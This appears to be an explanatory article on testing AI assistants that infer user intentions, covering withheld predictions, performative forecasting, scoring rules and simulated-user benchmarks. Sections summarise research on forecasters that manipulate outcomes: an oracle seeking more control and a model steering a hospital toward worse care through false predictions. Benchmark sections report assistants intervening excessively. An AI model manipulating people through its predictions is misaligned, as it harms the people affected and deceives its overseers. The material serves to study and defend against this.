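The 62% comes from people who have used the assistant for months and get no help on one occasion. If Ana has developed a habit of declining Thursday meetings after a year of seeing drafted refusals, she may decline the next one without a draft, and the assistant's prediction will count as correct even though the assistant created the habit. This is carry-over, the effect of earlier exposure on a later choice that is meant to be free of it. Suppose the assistant would be right only 55% of the time about similar people who had never used it. The effect of exposure estimated from the withheld set would then be 16 points, while the total effect would be 23.

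If Ana usually gets a draft refusal for meetings like this one, she may also take its absence as a hint that she should go. For medical scores, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be reasonable to replace a withheld score with one based on expert opinion alone, without telling doctors which patients this affects. The makers could similarly show Ana a generic pair of drafts, one accepting and one declining. She would be less likely to notice that anything was missing, but the makers would no longer see how she answers an invitation without drafts.

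Withholding whole weeks gives habits some time to fade. The makers should choose the weeks separately for each person, since a week that everyone shares might contain a public holiday. They can also discard the first part of each withheld period as a *washout*, as drug trials do when patients switch treatments. A two-week washout in a four-week period discards half of the withheld decisions. If accuracy is still changing after the washout, the washout was too short. Steady accuracy is only weak evidence that habits have faded, because a habit can outlast its cause, as it did in the ultimatum game experiments.

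The makers can avoid carry-over from Ana's own use by withholding the assistant from some new users from their first day. The price is a wider margin of error. Some people are more predictable than others, so 20 decisions by one person tell the tester less than one decision each by 20 people. If the correlation between the results for two decisions by the same person is 0.1, then withholding 20 decisions from each of 50 people multiplies the variance by

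$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.1 = 2.9.$$

The 1,000 decisions then give only as much precision as about 345 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 5. Withholding individual decisions at random from 500 users, about two from each, would keep the margin near 3.3 points.

Running both designs would let the makers estimate carry-over. In this example, accuracy is 62% on the decisions withheld from regular users and 55% for the people who never had the assistant, so carry-over accounts for 7 points. But the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so a tester who wants to measure carry-over needs many more than 50 people.

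Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a similar problem with doctors, who may learn how a risk score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without a score. They suggest assigning some doctors only patients whose scores are withheld, but they don't consider lasting changes in doctors' habits a serious concern, because they can treat the new habits as part of the changing world that an updated score has to predict. That is reasonable for a risk score, but not for a tester who wants to know whether the assistant detected Ana's intentions or shaped them.

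The assistant can affect even people who have never used it, through their colleagues. If six people's assistants decline the same meeting, the organiser may cancel it, or Ana may decide it isn't worth attending. The makers could withhold the assistant from whole teams instead. Five teams of ten would supply the 1,000 decisions, but with so few teams the makers would struggle to distinguish the assistant's effect from ordinary differences between teams.

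### When withholding changes the response to everything else

How much help the makers withhold can also change how people respond to the help they still get. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) starts from an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw a computer-generated risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who sees scores half the time might ignore them to treat defendants consistently, but rely on them if every case had one. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of using the scores in every case.

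In Raji and Liu's simplest model, a person is more likely to follow a recommendation they disagree with if a larger share of their past cases came with a recommendation. Suppose Ana's chance of following a draft is 0.3 + 0.4*e*, where *e* is the share of invitations that come with drafts, and that always following the drafts would raise her rate of declining by 40 points. If every invitation comes with a draft, she follows 70% of them, and they raise her rate of declining by 28 points. If the makers withhold half of the drafts, she follows only 50% of the rest, and the measured effect is 20 points. If they withhold a tenth, the measured effect is 26.4 points. Withholding fewer drafts brings the measured effect closer to the effect in normal use, at least if people behave like this.

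Raji and Liu also consider people who tire of warnings and people who stop trusting a system after seeing its mistakes. Fatigue reverses the error. Someone who sees half as many warnings is better able to act on each one, so the experiment overestimates the effect of showing them all.

Raji and Liu used data from the Wisconsin cases to simulate several judges and varied how the scores were divided among them. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. These numbers come from assumed models, not observations of real judges. The original experimenters' test for influence between cases can't detect whether judges respond to the overall share of cases with scores, because it reshuffles the order of the cases and leaves that share unchanged.

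Raji and Liu recommend randomising decision-makers as well as cases. For the calendar assistant, the makers could withhold 10% of drafts from some users and 50% from others, then check whether the two groups treat the remaining drafts differently.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The withheld set can be used to determine what the system learns, as well as to measure its accuracy. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this second use for a far more powerful system, an oracle, which is an AI that can only answer questions. They worried that a very intelligent oracle could still use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control.

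Their *counterfactual oracle* gives its answer before a random event decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle receives no reward and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer. But occasionally there is an "erasure". Nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the oracle on its accuracy. If *E* is the erasure, *o* the answer, *F* the quantity in question and *S* the scoring rule, the reward is

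$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The answer that earns the most is the oracle's honest estimate of what will happen if nobody reads it.

Scoring only forecasts that are erased before the user sees them removes the reward for self-fulfilling answers. Suppose Ana declines 60% of a certain kind of invitation when she sees no forecast or a forecast of 60%, but 95% when she sees a forecast of 100%. If the makers score the forecasts she reads, a forecast of 60% has an average squared error of 0.24 and a forecast of 100% has an error of only 0.05, so the assistant scores better by pushing her to decline. When the forecast is erased, she declines 60% of the time whatever the assistant predicted, so a forecast of 60% still has an error of 0.24, but a forecast of 100% has an error of 0.40.

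Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on those people read, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the prediction. That is the right thing to predict when testing intent inference, but a user who wants to know what will actually happen would find every profit forecast too low.

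One drawback of this design is that erasures must be rare. The system learns only from answers that people don't read, but people must read most of its answers for it to be useful. If Ana gets five invitations a week and the makers erase 1% of the forecasts, she supplies two or three usable results a year. The makers would have to pool results from many users, which makes it harder to learn what is peculiar to Ana. Another drawback is that although the scoring doesn't reward manipulative answers, it doesn't stop a poorly trained system from producing one by accident, and people may then read it.

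A missing answer can also change events. If investors depend on a famous forecast, its sudden absence may alarm them. An accurate oracle would predict the alarm, but that prediction is of little use to people who read the forecast on a normal day. The calendar assistant has a milder form of this problem if Ana takes a missing draft as a hint.

Even when a system withholds its prediction, other systems' predictions can also influence the user. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second one's answer, which might bring back the self-fulfilling predictions that the design was meant to prevent. Similarly, Ana's email program may suggest replies to the same invitations as her calendar assistant. If each product independently withholds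 a random 10% of its suggestions, Ana will make only about 100 of the calendar assistant's 1,000 withheld decisions without a suggestion from either product. The two companies could fix this by agreeing to withhold suggestions for the same decisions.

Finally, the argument works only if the oracle's reward depends on one question at a time. Suppose the makers try several versions of the assistant for a year each and keep the one that most accurately predicts decisions where the draft is withheld. A version whose drafts have made its users' choices more habitual could score highest, because the habits carry over into those decisions, and the makers would again be rewarding influence without intending to.

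### Can a scoring rule remove the incentive to influence?

Erasure leaves most predictions unscored, so researchers have looked for ways to score the ones people read. This is difficult because even a proper scoring rule can reward a dishonest forecast when the forecast influences events.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows how this happens. Suppose Ana would decline 70% of the time, and a displayed forecast moves her a fifth of the way towards it. Under squared-error scoring, the forecast that scores best is about 77%. Ana then declines 71% of the time, so the forecast is too high. It still scores better than a forecast of 70% because it makes her behaviour slightly more predictable. Chan finds that penalties for misreporting reduce this exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying entirely on the penalties eliminates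 it. However, the size of the penalty depends on how far the forecast is from the true probability, which is unknown, and Chan leaves open how to penalise an algorithm. A withheld set could help with both problems by providing an estimate of the true rate for groups of similar invitations and an error for the assistant's training to reduce.

A less ambitious aim is to reward forecasts that come true after people have read them. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under fairly mild assumptions the highest-scoring forecast is almost never one of these. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with three or more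 outcomes, so the method would fail for an assistant that predicts "yes", "no" or "no reply". Even where the method works, it doesn't give the tester silent accuracy, as the earlier example of a 50% forecast showed.

Another approach is to ask conditional questions. If a forecast influences Ana only by determining whether she gets a draft, then "Will she decline with a draft?" and "Will she decline without one?" each have an answer that doesn't depend on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that conditional questions have correct answers as long as the conditions capture all of the forecast's influence. If Ana also reads the percentage, these conditions don't capture all of it, so the proof doesn't apply.

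In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin give a more practical reason to predict the outcome of each option. They discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The model was accurate on the old records, but only because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If doctors had sent them home because of the low rating, some could have died. Separate predictions for intensive care and home treatment would have shown that sending them home was dangerous.

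But conditional predictions also make a new kind of manipulation possible, because only the prediction for the chosen option can be checked. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of patients who have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A model scored for accuracy does better if the hospital gives them ordinary care, since an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. The model can steer the hospital toward ordinary care by falsely predicting that extra care would be even deadlier, and nobody will discover the error because no patient gets extra care.

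Hudson's solution uses two or more competing models and scores each one on how much more accurate it is than its rivals. A model then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps its rivals just as much. If one model misreports the effect of extra care, another can gain by reporting it accurately and leading the hospital to try that care. Hudson proves that honest reporting about the chosen option is the best strategy under this arrangement, though the main proofs assume that every model has the true probabilities. In toy experiments, the competition also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

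Hudson notes that an earlier method gets honest conditional predictions from a single model by giving every option some chance of being chosen at random. A hospital can't reasonably do this when one option is much worse, but a calendar assistant can because the worst consequence is usually that Ana has to write her own reply. Randomly withholding drafts is therefore probably the better method for her assistant, and it doesn't require assuming that competing models know the truth.

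### Learning from logged predictions

The makers may already have years of logs and want to know how much of the behaviour in them came from the predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that this is generally impossible if the old system always made the same prediction from the same information. Suppose the displayed chance of declining depended only on how busy Ana's week was. She declines more in busy weeks, but the log can't show whether the workload or the display was responsible, because they always rose together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the makers can separate the two, provided that they recorded the predictions:

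- **The predictions were partly random.** If the assistant sometimes displayed 60% and sometimes 70% in equally busy weeks, the makers can compare her replies. The comparison covers only predictions that the old system had some chance of making.
- **The predictions followed a more complicated pattern than the person's own behaviour.** Suppose Ana's own tendency to decline rises in a straight line with her workload, while the displayed forecast follows a curve. A matching curve in her replies must then come from the display.
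- **The predictions came in categories.** If the assistant drafts a refusal whenever its forecast reaches 80%, the makers can compare invitations just below the cutoff with those just above it. A sudden jump in refusals is probably due to the drafts.

Randomness is the safest of the three methods because the makers control it. The argument from curves fails if Ana's own tendency isn't a straight line, and the makers can't tell from the log alone whether it is. The comparison at the cutoff measures a draft's effect when the forecast is near 80%, but applying that result to a forecast of 30% requires assuming that a draft has the same effect at every forecast level. All three methods also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't influence anyone else.

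Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on census data with simulated reactions to predictions. When one of the conditions held, a model that took the old predictions as an input could forecast how people would respond to a new system. When none held, including the old predictions made the forecasts worse, so adding them to the training data isn't enough by itself.

Logs are easiest to use when the makers have also recorded the chance that the system would withhold each prediction. They can then correct for uneven withholding with *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each withheld result by its chance of being withheld. Suppose the assistant withheld drafts less often in busy weeks, when people need them most:

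| Weeks | Invitations | Chance of withholding | Withheld | Correct | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 80 | 80 ÷ 0.1 = 800 |
| Quiet | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 ÷ 0.5 = 500 |

A simple count gives 330 correct predictions out of 600, or 55%. That is too low because the count includes five times as many decisions from quiet weeks as from busy weeks, and the assistant is less accurate in quiet weeks. The weighted total is 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%, which is the silent accuracy for all the invitations. But each correct prediction from a busy week counts as ten, so a few lucky guesses can change the result noticeably. If the chance of withholding were 1%, each would count as a hundred.

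### How much help to withhold

If the withheld set is used only to measure accuracy, its required size depends on the precision the makers want and hardly at all on the number of users. About 1,000 independent decisions give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and about 9,000 give a margin of 1 point, whether users make a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. A large company can therefore measure silent accuracy while withholding a tiny share of its help.

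Retraining on the withheld decisions usually takes more of them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost of withholding *n* cases out of *N* as

$$k_1 n + k_2(n)(N - n),$$

where *k*<sub>1</sub> is the average cost of a case without the system's help, and *k*<sub>2</sub>(*n*) is the average cost of a case with help from a system trained on *n* withheld cases. Suppose a missing draft costs a user one minute, and the retrained assistant's mistakes waste an average of 100/*n* minutes per decision. With 10,000 decisions, the best number to withhold is 1,000, which costs 1,900 minutes in total. Withholding 500 costs 2,400 minutes, while withholding 1,500 costs only about 2,070, so it is better to withhold slightly too many than slightly too few. The best number grows with the square root of *N*, so with four times as many decisions it only doubles.

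Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases, so a new score trained on these women's records would underestimate the danger. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the recommended group from whom to withhold the score was about 10,300 women under one version of the method and about 13,300 under another, or roughly 3% of the total. The two versions predicted almost the same number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size of this group makes little difference near the optimum. These estimates come from published figures and artificial data because the original patient records weren't available.

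The women without scores would be more likely to develop the condition, because their doctors would be worse at deciding who needs aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding scores can still be the ethical choice, because otherwise the score would gradually become less accurate for everybody. They acknowledge that in some settings leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, so the makers have to settle for a less accurate score.

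The stakes are rarely that high with a calendar assistant, but a missing reminder about a medical appointment matters more than a missing draft. The makers can exclude such decisions from those they withhold, as long as they don't claim to have measured the assistant's accuracy on them. When they withhold individual decisions, they can also spread the inconvenience by limiting how many any one person loses in a month. When they withhold the assistant entirely from some people, the same 50 users bear all the inconvenience, which is a reason to ask for volunteers first and then choose the 50 at random from them.

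## Can simulated users or outside judges replace the person?

All the tests so far have needed a real Ana, and any of them could disturb her a little. The makers could instead use a simulated user, a language model or program that plays the part of the person, or have outsiders judge recordings of what somebody did. No real choice is at stake, and the makers can run thousands of tests overnight and repeat each one exactly. But there is no longer anybody to ask or observe, so someone else has to decide what the right answer was.

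### Writing the intention before the test

One solution is to choose an intention first and give it to a simulated user. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with apps such as email, shopping and calendars. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the researchers checked them. Another model plays the user. It receives a goal, such as putting a meeting with Alice on the calendar, and has to tap through the apps screen by screen. The assistant sees the taps and notifications but not the goal, and it can offer to do something. The simulated user accepts or rejects the offer, and a program checks whether the task is complete at the end.

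*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with conversations. A "Planner" model works from a hidden goal and chooses which details the user will reveal at each turn, and a second model turns these into natural messages. In one dialogue, a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading the hatchback after work tomorrow. One assistant just wishes them well, while another suggests packing the car in reverse order of installation, which is the kind of help the benchmark rewards. The Planner writes the marking criteria before the assistant replies, so the reply can't influence them, and a model judge then gives a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

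Both designs avoid the problem of people who, like Ana, may not have made up their minds, but only by leaving them out. The simulated phone user has a goal from the first turn. The person with the hatchback has whatever unspoken needs the Planner assigned, whereas a real person who signs off like that may just want the conversation to end.

### Labelling activity afterwards

Other benchmarks start with recorded activity and add the intention later. For *PIRA-Bench*, Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed sequences of about 32 screenshots to three annotators, who wrote down what they thought the user would want to do next. An intention counts as correct if at least two annotators named it. Each recording comes with three different user profiles, and the right answer can depend on the profile. After a search for housing, for example, the assistant should suggest expensive property to a wealthy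 user and cheap rentals to a student. The person who made the recording can't have been all three users, so the labels describe what somebody with a given profile would plausibly want.

Shao and colleagues tested Coco with ten real users and also built a benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, without real users. They had the language model Kimi-K2.6 go through recordings of computer tasks and decide, moment by moment, whether the user would welcome help. The model did this for four personas, ranging from someone who likes to automate everything to someone who wants to learn and prefers help only when stuck.

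*SESSIONINTENTBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used models to propose intentions for 10,905 Amazon browsing sessions, and crowd workers rated a sample of the results. One task is to judge how likely the shopper is to look at a particular product, given what they have viewed so far and the proposed intention. The shopper did look at that product next, but a model that correctly predicts this is marked wrong if the workers thought it unlikely.

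Act2Intention is different because its real intentions come from the users, who typed them when they switched apps. Yan and colleagues added 59,362 model-generated intentions for training but tested only on the real ones. A user's own report is a better criterion than an onlooker's guess, but asking for it can change the user's behaviour (the question-behaviour effect).

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks human annotators whether the assistant's response was acceptable, rather than whether it identified an intention, and doing nothing can be the right response. In one scenario, the user's files authorise a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Another added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive. An outsider can make that judgement reliably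 because the restriction is written down.

| Benchmark | Size | Who or what decides | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathani and colleagues: PARE | 143 scenarios | Scenario's completion check | 42% completed |
| Harfi and colleagues: ProactBench | 624 scored moments in 198 dialogues | Model judge, using the Planner's criteria | 37% passed once the user's task was finished, 75% mid-conversation |
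| Chai and colleagues: PIRA-Bench | 100 recordings, 3 profiles each | Two of three annotators, with a model matching answers | 28 out of 100 |
| Shao and colleagues: OSWorld-Persona | 3,279 decisions in 108 sessions | Model playing the user | F1 of 0.48, up from 0.19 before adaptation |
| Yan and colleagues: Act2Intention | 13,149 real intentions from 90 people | The user's own statement | 54% of next-intention categories correct |
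| Pei and colleagues: HALO | 8,000 responses to 400 scenarios | One human annotator per response | 73% acceptable |

These scores measure different things, so a higher one doesn't mean an easier benchmark or a better assistant. But two of the benchmarks found the same fault, which is that the systems intervene too much. Pei and colleagues found that 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. Chai and colleagues included recordings in which the annotators found no intention, and scored each system on them with

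$$\frac{1}{1+\ln(1+n)},$$

where *n* is the average number of intentions it wrongly proposed per recording. GPT-5.2 scored 31% when it worked without extra software to keep track of the user's tasks. That implies about eight invented intentions per recording. The system with the best overall score still invented between one and two.

### What agreement between judges can show

To check their model judge, Harfi and colleagues had 17 people mark a sample of 60 replies using the same criteria. The raters agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the 45 replies with at least three ratings, the majority mark matched the judge's 64% of the time and differed by more than one grade on only three replies. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.59. These figures may be slightly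 too high, because the researchers excluded one person for agreeing too little with the judge, under a rule they had set in advance.

This is reasonable evidence that people and the model apply the criteria in similar ways. It doesn't show whether the criteria capture what the user wanted, because the raters had to take them as given. A second study came closer to testing that by having people compare a model's ordinary replies with replies it wrote after it was given the criteria. People preferred the replies written with the criteria in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. So the criteria describe something people like, at least when they are reading somebody else's conversation.

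The human score on PIRA-Bench calls for the same caution. People scored 90 out of 100, while the best system scored 28. But these people saw the same screenshots as the annotators who produced the labels, so their score shows that onlookers tend to agree with each other.

Suppose a recording shows Ana opening Thursday's invitation, then her report, then her calendar. Three annotators conclude that she is going to decline, but she is actually checking whether she can finish the report early and attend. If each annotator has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and adding more annotators would raise that further. But if they all make the same mistakes because they rely on the same misleading evidence, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many annotators there are.

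Outsiders don't always agree, even when they have all the evidence. Two reviewers checked each of the HALO scenarios for qualities such as realistic timing and adequate evidence. They agreed on whether to approve a scenario 59% of the time, which is no better than chance for reviewers who each approve 74% of scenarios. The researchers brought in a third reviewer for most of the disputed cases and revised 111 scenarios. A single annotator gave the final verdict on each assistant response, so we can't tell how often a second would have agreed.

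The Act2Intention recordings would allow a more direct check. Annotators could label them without seeing what the users had typed, and researchers could then count how often the labels matched what the users typed. Self-reports are imperfect, but even a rough figure would be more informative than another measure of agreement among outsiders.

### How simulated users compare with real ones

The best comparisons use τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents in which a model normally plays a customer with a request, such as returning an order or changing a flight. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a similarity score out of 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against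 one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of complaining. As a result, the agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the agents too favourably, and more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

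However, the error in success rates was smaller than the difference in behaviour might suggest. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates for tasks of similar difficulty were off by about 10 percentage points on average. Groups of people differed from each other by 8 points on the same measure, so much of the simulator's error could be ordinary variation.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with a simulated customer can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 retail tasks on which the agent had succeeded an average of 50% of the time with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall rates were close, but the average error across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks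 where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%.

Part of the first gap is probably an artefact of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used the results of five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five about 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may only have been difficult. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the second gap. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so it should, if anything, have done better on a second try at tasks picked for a 60% result. However, there were only three tasks at each level.

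The errors also varied with the real users' dialect. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customer represented the second group less accurately. With the same agent, switching the simulated customer from one version of Claude to another raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

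The people in both studies were also acting, following the researchers' written instructions about what to want. The studies compare how people and models pursue an assigned goal, but they don't test whether a simulated Ana would form the same intention as the real one, given the same invitation and workload. That question is important for intent inference and probably harder to answer.

### When related models write, act and judge

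Suppose a language model has learned to associate being busy with declining meetings. It writes a scenario in which Ana has a deadline and intends to decline a meeting. A second, related model plays Ana and behaves accordingly. The assistant, built on a third, infers that she will decline, and a fourth marks the inference correct. The assistant gets full marks even though nobody has checked whether busy people do decline meetings. No real person has been influenced, but the association shared by the models has contaminated the test.

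ProactBench gives some idea of how large this effect could be. GPT-5.4 was both the Planner and the judge, and GPT-5.5 scored highest at offering useful help after the user's task was finished. On a sample of 50 dialogues, GPT-5.5 stayed first with all three judges tested, but its lead over the next model fell from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. Even the smaller leads may be too large, since all three judges used criteria that GPT-5.4 had written.

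Nathani and colleagues tried different models as the simulated phone user on 50 of their scenarios. These are the shares of each assistant's proposals that the user accepted:

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
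| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% |

They report no sign that models favour themselves, because Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every user. But the gaps between assistants changed with the user in ways that could reflect favouritism. Claude's lead over GPT-5 was 9 points with GPT-5-mini as the user and 15 with Claude as the user. Switching the user from GPT-5-mini to Qwen raised Qwen's own acceptance rate by 15 points and the others' by at most 7. The gaps may also have changed because a strict user spreads the assistants' acceptance rates out and a lenient one bunches them together.

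They also describe the ranking of assistants as stable, but the ranking by tasks completed changed with the model playing the user. Gemini completed 10.5 points fewer than Claude with GPT-5-mini as the user, but 8 points more with Qwen.

Quality checks can also reinforce a model's tendencies. For Act2Intention's training data, Yan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write personas based on real users' histories. Models then generated new intentions to suit each persona, and DeepSeek-R1 tried to reconstruct the persona from those intentions. The researchers discarded sequences whose reconstructed persona didn't match the original closely enough. This removes nonsense, but also simulated users who act out of character, as real people often do. Human raters who didn't know the source of the intentions rated real ones 4.19 out of 5 for realism, those generated from real users' personas 3.91, and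 those generated from invented personas 3.55.

Shao and colleagues kept an OSWorld-Persona label only if Kimi-K2.6 gave the same answer in two further runs. This removes labels that change between runs, but not mistakes that Kimi makes consistently. Other models reached F1 scores of 0.27 to 0.39 when given the exact persona description that Kimi had used, and 0.35 to 0.48 when they had instead adapted to a set of Kimi's decisions. Examples may just be clearer than descriptions, but the models may also have learned Kimi's particular way of playing the persona.

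Human judges help limit favouritism between related models. GPT5.6-Sol wrote the scenarios for HALO, and the related model GPT5.6-Luna came last among the five proprietary models, with 52% of its responses judged acceptable. That result shows no visible sign of favouritism, although Luna might have done even worse on scenarios written by a different model or person.

### A simulated user can be influenced too

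A simulated user that sees suggestions can react to them, which reintroduces exposure effects, but these may differ from the effects on people. One simulated user accepted about 80% of a Claude assistant's proposals, while another accepted 50% from the same assistant. Nathani and colleagues told the user model to be strict and reject vague offers, and they acknowledge that it doesn't capture fatigue or differences in how much people trust an assistant. The user model also already knows its goal, so it poorly represents someone who is undecided and takes the easiest option.

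Other simulated users give positive feedback too easily. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a request for a YouTube channel package with a name, description, logo and banner. The simulated user was about equally positive whether the agent delivered files or only prompts for making the images.

This matters even if a simulator behaves exactly like a real user when it is shown nothing. The earlier assistant had a silent accuracy of 70% but scored 79% when 30% of users followed whatever it displayed. If its silent accuracy were also 70% with simulated users, but 60% of them followed the display, it would score 88%.

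Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using open-loop tests, in which the user has no chance to react. HALO resets the scenario before each response, and ProactBench has every assistant reply at the same points in a fixed conversation. These tests can't show what happens after a user has received a month of unwanted reminders.

With a simulated user, unlike with Ana, the makers can run the same user twice from the same starting point, once with the suggestion and once without, and see what the suggestion changed. The result applies only to the simulator, but the makers can use it to check their own methods. For example, they could program 30% of simulated users to follow every suggestion, then see whether their analysis of a withheld set recovers the 30%.

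These tests are also good for finding faults and eliminating weak systems. On PIRA-Bench, 92% of the intentions GPT-5.2 proposed were correct when the recordings contained only relevant screens, but this fell to 51% when they also contained idle scrolling and random browsing. Developers can fix that fault without knowing what any particular user intended. Large differences between systems are informative too. The smallest of Google's models in the PARE test completed 3% of the scenarios, compared with 42% for the best, and real users are very unlikely to reverse that ranking. But a different simulated user or judge could easily erase a lead of five points.
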